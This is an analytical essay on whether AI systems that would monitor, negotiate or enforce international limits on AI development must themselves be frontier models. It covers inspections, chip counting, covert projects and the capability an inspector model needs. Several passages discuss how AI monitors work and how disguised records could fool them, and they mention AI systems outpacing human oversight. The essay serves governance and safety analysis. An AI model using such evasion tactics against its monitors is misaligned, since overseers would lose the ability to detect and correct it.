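# The bootstrapping problem for AI systems that would support limits on AI development

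## What the objection says and the terms it uses

The bootstrapping problem is an objection to plans to use AI to help slow or limit AI development. These AI systems would check whether companies and countries keep to agreed limits, help rivals reach agreements, or help enforce them. The objection is that an AI good enough for this work would be one of the most advanced in the world. Building it might intensify the race its builders hoped to stop, and rivals might not trust whoever built it.

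In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that AI systems were getting close to improving themselves without human oversight and called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). A month later, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The objection applies to any of those tools that are themselves AI systems.

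### Capability restraint

Much of the vocabulary comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) defines an AI developer's capability frontier as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range as the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range, and three "security factors" determine whether a civilisation succeeds. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks where the range and the frontier lie, and forecasts where the next step in development will lead. Capability restraint slows or steers development so that it stays within the range.

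Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

Capability restraint means steering, slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. The term covers one company's caution, limits on computing power or money, mutual promises that the parties can check, government enforcement and boycotts. In a 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith separates individual from collective forms. Individually, a developer with a lead can use that lead for safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Neither choice needs anyone else's consent, but the lead may be short, and the developers who stay in the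 race still pose the same danger. Collective restraint involves several actors who slow down because of an arrangement among them or an authority over them. Carlsmith thinks this is fairly promising within a country, where a government can regulate, and much harder between countries, where no equivalent authority exists.

An example from the same essay shows why knowledge of the other side matters. Two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If country A gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If its rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When A expects the rival to rush, A has reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves A in the stronger position if humanity survives. When A expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so A may well prefer to hold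 back. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Credible evidence that the rival is holding back could therefore change a government's behaviour without any threat. It would not sway a government that thinks the extinction risk is nonsense, and Carlsmith makes the same exception.

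### What the AI would do

Restraint-support AI is AI that helps monitor compliance with limits on AI development, helps parties agree on those limits, or helps enforce them. All three uses appear in Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety*, which argues for directing as much AI labour as possible at the security factors.

AI systems could help monitor compliance with an agreement, such as one between the United States and China barring AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes a scheme in which each country's inspectors work inside the other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff communications, work logs, code and compute telemetry (the running record of what a company's chips are doing). To get through all this material, the inspectors might direct AI agents to search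 it for possible violations and pass those on for further review. An AI system that examines a developer's confidential records in this way is an inspector model.

To coordinate, both sides must find a deal that they prefer to racing. Negotiators often miss such deals because each side would have to reveal what it would settle for. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that each party brief an AI delegate. The delegates would bargain through a neutral mediating system and bring back a proposal. A government could tell its delegate how long a pause it would accept, and what it would want in exchange, without telling the other government.

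Enforcement means acting against a party that breaks the limits or never accepted them. Carlsmith's list includes offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects. AI Frontiers mentions two such techniques as a fallback if inspections fail: corrupting a project's training data, and attacking its chips with malware like Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. An AI skilled at finding software flaws could prepare either attack.

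### The premises

The parts of the objection turn up in different writers' work, usually one at a time. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Effective restraint needs help from AI.
2. An AI able to give that help is at or near the frontier, the capability level of the most advanced AI systems at the time, including unreleased ones.
3. Building such an AI advances the frontier or provokes rivals.
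4. Rivals will not trust the AI's builder.

The conclusion is that the help comes too late, defeats its own purpose, or goes unused.

"Needs" in premise 1 could mean that no limit on AI development will work without AI help (the strong reading), or only that AI help makes limits cheaper, more thorough or easier to accept (the weak reading). Carlsmith holds something like the weak reading, with reservations. *Paths and waystations* lists, as one milestone worth aiming for, AI labour that helps make a global pause possible, but Carlsmith adds that if the main bottleneck is political will, it is unclear how much such labour would achieve on its own. The 2026 essay calls restraint "an especially political problem", and therefore plausibly harder to advance with automated labour than technical research is. AI Frontiers rejects the strong reading, arguing that human inspectors with access to records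 that companies already keep could verify a slowdown without any new invention.

Premise 2 depends on the word "frontier", and the frontier moves. If a job demands a fixed level of ability, a model that can only just do it this year will soon be behind the frontier, and the premise will then be false. The premise stays true only if the job gets harder as the systems under inspection improve. That is plausible for catching a capable AI that hides what it is doing, but much less so for reading purchase records. A model may also lack the reliability a job needs rather than general capability. The Forethought sketches include an AI auditor that would read all of one organisation's data, report to a second organisation on agreed questions, and then delete the data. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* rates this as technologically difficult because the really useful versions may need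 very high reliability of certain kinds. A lab could conceivably improve reliability on a narrow task without making a more powerful model.

Premise 3 joins two worries, acceleration and provocation. On acceleration, Carlsmith lists "capabilities externalities" among the objections to using AI for safety, meaning that the effort itself speeds up AI progress. He lists separately the danger that talk of safety gives cover to people pushing ahead with dangerous systems. On provocation, Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rival states see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. They discuss powerful AI in general, but an AI that could disable other countries' projects seems a clear case of what they have in mind.

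*If you can't trust, then verify* describes a discouraging precedent for premise 4 and an encouraging one. Over decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spy agency would hide something in it. But for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. An inspector model is software running on chips, so the failure to agree on a chip is a closer comparison than the success of human inspectors.

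### Three thresholds

Whether help comes "too late" depends on what else has happened by then, and three levels of capability matter. The useful threshold is the lowest capability at which an AI makes a real difference to a given restraint task. The danger threshold is the capability at which an AI could disempower humanity despite the precautions in place. The threshold for automated AI research is the capability at which AI systems do most of the work of developing more capable ones. It lies between the other two, or possibly below both.

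None of these thresholds is fixed. The useful threshold varies with the task. Carlsmith suggests that helping with coordination may take less capability than alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The danger threshold is defined relative to the precautions in place, so better precautions raise it. Once AI reaches the threshold for automated research, AI development speeds up, because each improvement helps produce the next.

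A little algebra shows how these fit together. Call the useful threshold *U*, the danger threshold *D*, and the speed at which frontier capability grows *v*. If the speed is constant, the time in which AI is useful for restraint but not yet able to take over is

*T* = (*D* − *U*) / *v*

Carlsmith calls this zone the "sweet spot" and is unsure that it exists. It does not exist if *U* is as high as *D*. If *U* is only slightly lower, or *v* is large, developers pass through the zone before anyone can use it. Restraint lowers *v* and so lengthens *T*, but restraint that depends on AI cannot start until the frontier has reached *U*. If AI research is automated before then, *T* will be shorter because *v* will already have jumped. Carlsmith calls this kind of problem "uneven capability arrival". However, the order in which capabilities arrive is not fixed. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential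 Security* (2025) argues that developers can bring particular applications forward, for instance by collecting specialised training data, and that even a small speed-up could make a protective capability arrive before the risky one it is meant to counter.

All of this treats capability as a single number. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who sharply criticized *AI for AI safety* in its comments, called that "obviously an oversimplification" but acceptable in a toy model, so long as readers remember that it is one. Carlsmith had said much the same in a footnote to the earlier essay, noting that AI capability has many dimensions and that the aim is to stay out of the unsafe regions of that larger space. The simplification matters especially for premise 2. An AI might be excellent at reading logs but mediocre at designing new AI systems. It would then be past the useful threshold for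 monitoring but far from the frontier in the skill that drives the race.

Wentworth's more damaging complaint was about which developer the model's lines describe. Developers differ in what they can build and in what they can build safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. A cautious company may have years to spare by its own estimate while a careless rival has none.

### Which conclusion needs which premises

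The help comes too late only if restraint needs AI (premise 1) and the useful threshold is so high that AI research is already automated, or AI is already dangerous, by the time anyone reaches it. Premise 2 alone does not show that the threshold is this high, because if today's frontier AI is good enough for the job, the help is on time. The claim that help comes too late does not depend on trust or provocation.

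The claim that the project defeats its own purpose depends on premise 3, that building the AI speeds up or inflames the race, and on a judgement that this harm outweighs the project's benefits. If building an inspector model brings dangerous AI forward by a month and the resulting agreement delays it by two years, the project was worth it. The claim that the project speeds up the race also depends on premise 2, since a model well behind the frontier can do little to advance it. The claim that it inflames the race does not depend on premise 2, because a specialised tool for breaking into data centres might alarm a rival even if its other abilities were modest.

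Distrust of the builder (premise 4) is enough by itself to keep an AI from being used, however capable it is, but only in jobs that need the other side's consent. A government can refuse to let a foreign AI inspect its laboratories or mediate its negotiations, but a cyberattack doesn't need its consent. Distrust is therefore almost no obstacle to using AI for enforcement, though provocation is a greater problem for enforcement than for any other job.

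Every version of the objection relies on premise 1 to get from "this AI will not help" to "restraint will fail". Someone who rejects premise 1 can accept the other three and conclude only that people should pursue restraint by other means.

### A circle or a series of stages

The word "bootstrapping" suggests the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Engineers also use it for the way a computer starts, with a small program loading a larger one. The objection is much stronger if restraint-support AI resembles the impossible feat.

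In a vicious circle, each of two steps requires the other to come first. Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted by Carlsmith, see one in AI-assisted alignment research. They say the strategy has an "ordering error", since "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". Efforts to limit AI development could face two similar circles. Developers may need a pause for time to build a reliable inspector model, but need that model before they can agree to a pause. Or rivals may trust only an AI that they built together, but building it together requires the trust that the AI was supposed to replace.

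In a staged process, a weak first step works on its own and makes a stronger step possible. Drawing on the nuclear record, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system, along with the legal authority and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. AI Frontiers describes a similar sequence, in which human inspectors would secure the first slowdown, perhaps for many years, while the two countries developed more sophisticated verification. Forethought's sketches use the word "bootstrap" in this sense for AI arbitration of disputes, where work on less advanced versions could help solve the problems of better ones.

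A staged approach can also fail if frontier AI advances faster than verification, or if improving one part of the system damages another. On the second point, a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that each additional assurance that a rival is complying may expose strategically valuable information, and that efforts to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty. Better AI analysis makes inspectors more likely to catch a violation, but it also lets them infer more about everything else they see. A country that had accepted a crude inspection might therefore have good reason to refuse a more capable one.

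## Whether limits on AI can be verified without AI help

Governments negotiated arms treaties, and punished states that broke them, long before AI could help. The claim that restraint needs AI (premise 1) is most plausible for verification, because no government has had to track what a rival's AI laboratories are researching. If human inspectors with ordinary tools can track this research, the strong reading of the premise is false.

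### Inspectors inside the companies

An AI Frontiers article argues that limits on AI can be verified without AI help by putting human inspectors inside the lab, a scheme it calls whole-lab inspection. The scheme is a response to the common view that a slowdown must wait for monitoring devices that a hostile government cannot fool. The article doesn't dispute that such a government could extract the secret key from a chip, or flip its bits with a laser, and so pass off a forbidden training run as an innocent workload.

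Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. They also keep logs of experiments and of the jobs staff send to the chips. With access to these records, an inspector would see about as much as the company's head of information security. Inspectors would also work on site beside laboratory and data-centre staff, ask them about their projects, and examine the hardware by hand, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. To hide a large training run, a company would have to keep it out of the job logs, the chip telemetry and the office chat, and everyone who noticed it would have to lie when asked.

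Some limits would be easy to check without AI help. Inspectors could confirm that a refitted data centre can run finished models (inference) but not train new ones, or that a kill switch shuts a system down. To restrict automated AI research, they could look for work on capabilities among the jobs that use the most computing power. They could also cap how long AI agents may work unattended, track how much computing power a company uses to run its models in-house, and stop AI systems from launching training runs themselves.

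Limits on post-training are harder to verify. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further for particular skills, such as coding. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors measure how much more capable the model has become and bar its release if the gain is too large, or that they inspect the training data and allow only approved subjects, such as medicine. Judging whether a dataset labelled "medicine" also makes a model better at AI research takes an expert, whereas anyone can check how many hours an agent has been running. Measuring the gain in capability is also difficult, because the science of testing models is immature. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers may be unable to establish many important properties of AI systems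 even if engineers solve the security problems.

This scheme does not require AI agents, though they might help search the records, which fits the weak reading of premise 1. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. Treating their help as optional seems reasonable while humans do most of the research, since people can follow work that moves at human speed.

Inspectors from a rival country might steal trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that a determined state can steal them without inspections. Researchers move between laboratories, publish, and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. A foreign government could also bribe or coerce an employee, break into the network, or plant spyware in the hardware supply chain. If a country raced ahead in secret, its methods would soon leak to its rival.

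I think this is half an answer.

AI labs' secrets are already insecure, but an inspector would get everything as it happens, while a spy gets fragments, late and at some risk. Carlsmith takes this existing insecurity into account and still expects national security officials in the leading country to find free sharing very hard to accept, because it would erase their lead when a pause was supposed only to freeze it. Whole-lab inspection is therefore an option for governments that fear unrestrained AI more than losing a lead.

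### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspecting a declared laboratory reveals nothing about undeclared ones. To find hidden chips, AI Frontiers proposes that the few firms that make advanced AI chips hand over detailed records of production and sales. Auditors would compare the total with the computing power at declared sites, and a shortfall would mean that chips were missing. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats imagery as only one of several methods.

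Scher and Thiergart explain that the count should start from chips rather than buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A developer that cheated might never need a building large enough to be noticed. The chips, however, all come through a narrow supply chain. Governments could begin at once by sending inspectors to count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave.

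*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) turns this approach into a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000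 in 2025.

The limit on chips would make the training ban very hard to break with a legal cluster, unless the owners of many clusters linked them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. But the same 16 chips would pass 10²² in about two weeks. For runs only a little above that lower threshold, the coalition would depend on people to report themselves or each other.

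The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or threatens verification, but research cannot be counted like chips. Governments would instead interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence on each other. The drafters think this is manageable partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They also propose an indirect test, in which inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A new algorithm in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research. The test would not catch a government that saved its new algorithms for a covert project.

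The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) includes an estimate of how many chips might escape monitoring. The organisation, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a year-by-year scenario of what should happen, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly report that large data centres that governments could declare hold about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI. The initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and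 add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that some of the data centres would only serve customers. Customers' queries would stay as private as they are now, and slow links between the chips would make training there extremely inefficient. Research and training would happen in other centres, which would publish all their activity and have auditors on site from the United States, China and perhaps Singapore and Switzerland. Any scientist in the world could examine the published records, which would give the inspectors help that does not come from AI.

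The missing 1.5% could still be a large amount of computing power. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre listed by the research group Epoch AI, has about 1.1 million. A covert project could thus hold a tiny share of a much larger future stock and still have more computing power than any site on that list. Plan A's writers had different intuitions about covert projects while drafting it, and say they remain substantially uncertain.

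### Monitoring devices and the time they need

Plan A also relies on equipment that is not ready. Astral Codex Ten puts the preparation time at one to two years. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about the field as a whole. They judge that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research and development, although they think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. They also point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government can start sooner by letting foreign inspectors see more.

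Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, separate devices that intercept data passing between chips, and separate sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could have the human layers soonest, whereas a cheat could probably get round the technical ones until research on them makes substantial progress. But nobody knows how well the human layers would work, since the staff might all be too loyal to report a violation and might lie convincingly in interviews.

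Engineers have since worked out parts of the device-based layers in more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on every data-carrying cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later demand the original data, and a secure facility can check it against the hash without revealing its contents. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared job. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also from MIRI, combines network taps with recomputation, in which the verifier reruns declared jobs to confirm that they match what the chips did. The system is intended to be quick for engineers to add to existing data centres.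 Neither scheme depends on an AI that understands the research. With fingerprints and repeated calculations, a verifier can establish whether a declaration is true, but not whether the declared work is dangerous.

Limits on AI are harder to verify outside data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. A drone's software can run far from any cable an inspector could tap, and few armed forces would let a rival examine it.

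### How fast a covert project could catch up

A count of chips loses value as algorithms improve, because a given capability then takes fewer of them. Carlsmith illustrates this with an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Suppose that the leader pauses while a covert project, with a share *s* of the leader's computing power, continues. If the requirement halves every *h* months, the project draws level after

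*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*)

months. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. With a hundredth, it needs about 6.6, or 53 months. A 4-month halving time would cut these to 13 and 27 months.

The halving time is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so a project with a tenth of the computing power might need between 17 and 47 months. Their estimate also dates from before AI systems wrote much of the code at leading companies, and Carlsmith notes that automated AI research could make progress faster than in the past. But he expects a pause to slow progress by reducing the number of people working on capabilities and the computing power available for experiments.

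The formula also assumes that the covert project's algorithms improve as fast as the whole field's did before the pause. That could happen if the project stole or read other people's research, but a small group working alone would be slower. Kokotajlo guessed in the Lawfare interview that research with a tenth of the computing power goes about a third as fast. Applying that guess to the same examples gives very different results.

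| Share of leader's computing power | Halving time at the field's old pace | Catch-up at that pace | Catch-up if research slows as Kokotajlo guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 27 months | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 8 months | 53 months | 40 years |
| 10% | 4 months | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 4 months | 27 months | 20 years |

The last column is crude, and it ignores the possibility that the project's AI systems take over its research. But it suggests why Plan A can treat a hidden project as less of a threat than Carlsmith's example implies. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that a country which hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Under the simple formula, a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in about four years.

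Much therefore depends on whether the covert project can use everyone else's discoveries. Under Plan A it could, because the declared laboratories publish their research. One of the plan's authors acknowledges this in the discussion of further research. Because algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not, the plan lets declared projects add chips while heavily restricting algorithmic progress. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader worried that a covert project might instead invent a radically more efficient design. The reply was that such sudden leaps, at computing power far below the frontier, seem to have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but past rarity is weaker evidence once AI systems are searching for them.

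Under MIRI's treaty, a training run just under 10²² FLOP needs no approval. If algorithms kept improving at the 8-month rate, such a run could, after 53 months, match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved when governments signed. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the training limits repeatedly or enforce the ban on research effectively. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient today, but that advances in AI would weaken it. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, especially if it tightened the limits over time. But he thinks hidden algorithmic research could defeat a pause that lasts decades. Being highly confident that nobody was doing such research would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

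AI inspectors might help intelligence agencies search trade and electricity records for a covert project, but they could not read a laboratory's logs until someone had found the laboratory.

### When AI does the research

AI help matters more inside declared laboratories. AI Frontiers itself warns that AI systems that design their successors may work too fast for humans to oversee and soon become more capable than the people monitoring them. Kokotajlo imagines future AI researchers that think 100 times as fast as humans. A thousand of them would do as much thinking in a day as 100,000 people, so inspectors could read only a small sample of their work.

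Inspectors could still measure the physical inputs to AI research, since an experiment occupies chips for a certain time whether a person or an AI designed it. People could therefore begin to enforce limits without AI help, whether on the number of chips at a site, the size of training runs, or the speed of connections between chips. They could probably keep doing so, provided that governments adjusted the limits as algorithms improved. A complete halt to training in declared data centres would be even simpler to enforce, because inspectors would not need to understand any of the research.

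A ban on automated AI research could also begin with human inspectors. While people still run the laboratories, inspectors can question them and check which jobs they have handed to AI. If the ban comes later, few employees may understand the work well enough to answer. The discussion of covert projects under *Additional research for Plan A* adds that such projects become much more worrying if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion.

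The limits that could not last without AI help are those that let AI do some kinds of research but not others. Someone has to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and once research is automated, only other AI systems could read enough of it in time. Under Plan A, once the data centres run AI researchers as able as leading human experts, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people. This monitoring would demand much more of an AI system than sorting today's company records does.

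This is a problem for the kind of pause Carlsmith prefers, which would leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He sees that research as the main reason to buy time. A total halt would need less help from AI but would prevent much of that research. The strong reading of premise 1 is therefore wrong about how restraint can begin, but close to right about a long pause in which AI continues to do selected research.

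### Acting on the evidence

Even conclusive evidence of a violation leads to punishment only if someone acts on it. Someone has to decide whether missing chips are a clerical error or part of a covert project, and then accept the consequences of responding. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member has ever done so.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A goes into great detail about making computing power visible but has no decision procedures, and so contains only half of a deal. The plan does have a fail-safe in case the agreement breaks down, called mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would be able to destroy the new data centres built under the agreement, so that neither could use them to race.

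Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres, or leave them intact and race. Destruction would do certain, immediate and enormous economic damage. It also would not erase the United States' lead, because the United States could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere first. China might therefore decide to race even if it saw the violation clearly.

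The incentive to cheat is also disputed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the plan's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, which is meant to show that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader objects that China might sign and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the covert project succeeded. This is a fair objection to treating victory as the only motive, but a government that expected harsh retaliation would still have a reason not to cheat.

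Past agreements have failed for reasons that better inspection would not have fixed. In 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

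These failures count against AI-assisted verification as much as against human inspectors. An inspector model might produce clearer evidence and give officials fewer excuses to ignore it, but those officials would still decide how to respond.

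## How capable an AI must be to monitor, negotiate and enforce

According to premise 2, an AI able to help with restraint is at or near the frontier. Whether that is true depends on the job. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools, listed roughly from most to least achievable with present AI: group facilitation, automated negotiation, arbitration of disputes, introductions between people who could usefully work together, public oversight of institutions, and confidential monitoring of a deal. A treaty on AI would most need confidential monitoring, which Forethought puts last.

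Premise 2 soon becomes false for jobs that need a fixed level of capability, such as summarising a treaty, because frontier AI surpasses that level. It could stay true for jobs where the monitor has to keep pace with an opponent, such as catching a cheat who also has advanced AI. Whether it does depends on how large a lead the cheat's AI needs to fool the monitor.

### Reading a laboratory's records

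An AI that searches a company's records during a whole-lab inspection has to catch most violations and raise few enough false alarms that inspectors can review them all.

Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000,000 records a day, 10 of them violations, and a model catches 99% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The model will flag about 1,010 records a day, about 1,000 of them innocent. Checking each flagged record for 10 minutes would take 168 hours, which is a day's work for 21 inspectors on eight-hour shifts. Without the model, reading every record for one minute would take about 2,080 inspectors. The model therefore cuts the staff needed by about 99%, even though nearly all of its flags are false alarms.

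OpenAI has run something similar on its own coding agents, the AI systems that write and run code for its staff. According to IT Brief UK, its monitor covered tens of millions of agent records in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day and came from fewer than one record in 10,000, so they were at least ten times rarer than in the example. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. AI can already sort honest records at this scale. But employees can report only what they notice, so their reports are little help in judging whether the monitor would catch well-hidden violations. OpenAI also had no reason to deceive its own monitor.

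A laboratory that meant to cheat would disguise its records. It might label a capabilities experiment as a safety test, split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, or have an AI write a plausible paper trail. The table shows how the results in the example could change, using illustrative rates for the disguised records.

| Situation | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | Records flagged | Inspectors needed |
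|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest records | 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,010 | 21 |
| Disguised records | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,005 | 21 |
| Better disguise | 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,001 | 21 |
| Disguised records, more suspicious monitor | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20,009 | 417 |

The inspectors might not notice if the catch rate fell from 99% to 10%, because their workload would drop by only nine records out of about a thousand. They could measure the catch rate by planting disguised violations, much as OpenAI's testers did, but that would cover only the disguises they had thought of. They could also set the monitor to flag more records, but they would then need to hire about 400 more inspectors.

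Repeated checks help inspectors, up to a point. If a forbidden project leaves 10 records a day and the model has an independent 10% chance of catching each, the project has a 35% chance of escaping notice for a day and a 0.06% chance of escaping it for a week. But real records are not independent, because a disguise that works on the model once will probably work again. And a flag is useful only if the person who spends ten minutes reviewing it can also see through the disguise.

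If a cheater's AI has capability *C* and the inspectors have a built-in advantage *k*, the monitor needs a capability of about *C* − *k*. The inspectors have an advantage because a cheater must keep every kind of record consistent, while an inspector can check any of them, rerun a job or question an employee. If *k* is worth a year of AI progress, last year's best model is capable enough, and premise 2 is false for monitoring. If *k* is close to zero, the inspectors need a frontier model, and the laboratory they are inspecting may have a better one that it has not released. The size of *k* is unknown, and it probably differs between a company whose staff still understand the work and one whose research is mostly automated.

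A successful agreement would make the monitor's job easier. While AI development continues, *C* keeps rising and inspectors must keep replacing their model. If the agreement stops capability from rising in the declared laboratories, the capability needed to monitor them stops rising too.

### Finding data centres

To find undeclared computing power, an AI would search satellite images, permits and electricity records for buildings likely to house it. It would succeed if its list of candidates included every large site and was short enough to check.

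*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, but differences in cooling equipment explain the result. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary commercial air conditioning.

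Electricity records likewise become less useful as computing clusters get smaller. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, though cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also have loads like this. A hundred H100s draw about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of such customers.

These limits come from what a camera or a meter can record, so a more capable AI could do little about them. A narrow classifier can already extract most of the useful information in the images, so premise 2 is false for this job.

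Sites that escape detection could still break a strict treaty. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. Running at about half of full speed, the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 23 days, and 100 would reach it in less than eight months. A treaty that strict has to rely mainly on counting chips, because a cluster large enough to see from space could break the limit in two or three days.

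People still do much of the searching, with AI as an assistant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts learned from a newspaper that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. When images are not enough, the analysts use AI tools to search the web and local permit databases. Epoch estimates that by December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch is a small research group using ordinary AI tools and commercial images, so an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

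But most of those sites are in the United States, and their owners often announce them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations, which are easy to spot at American data centres, may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images can help show that a building is in use, though, because constantly running chips may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day.

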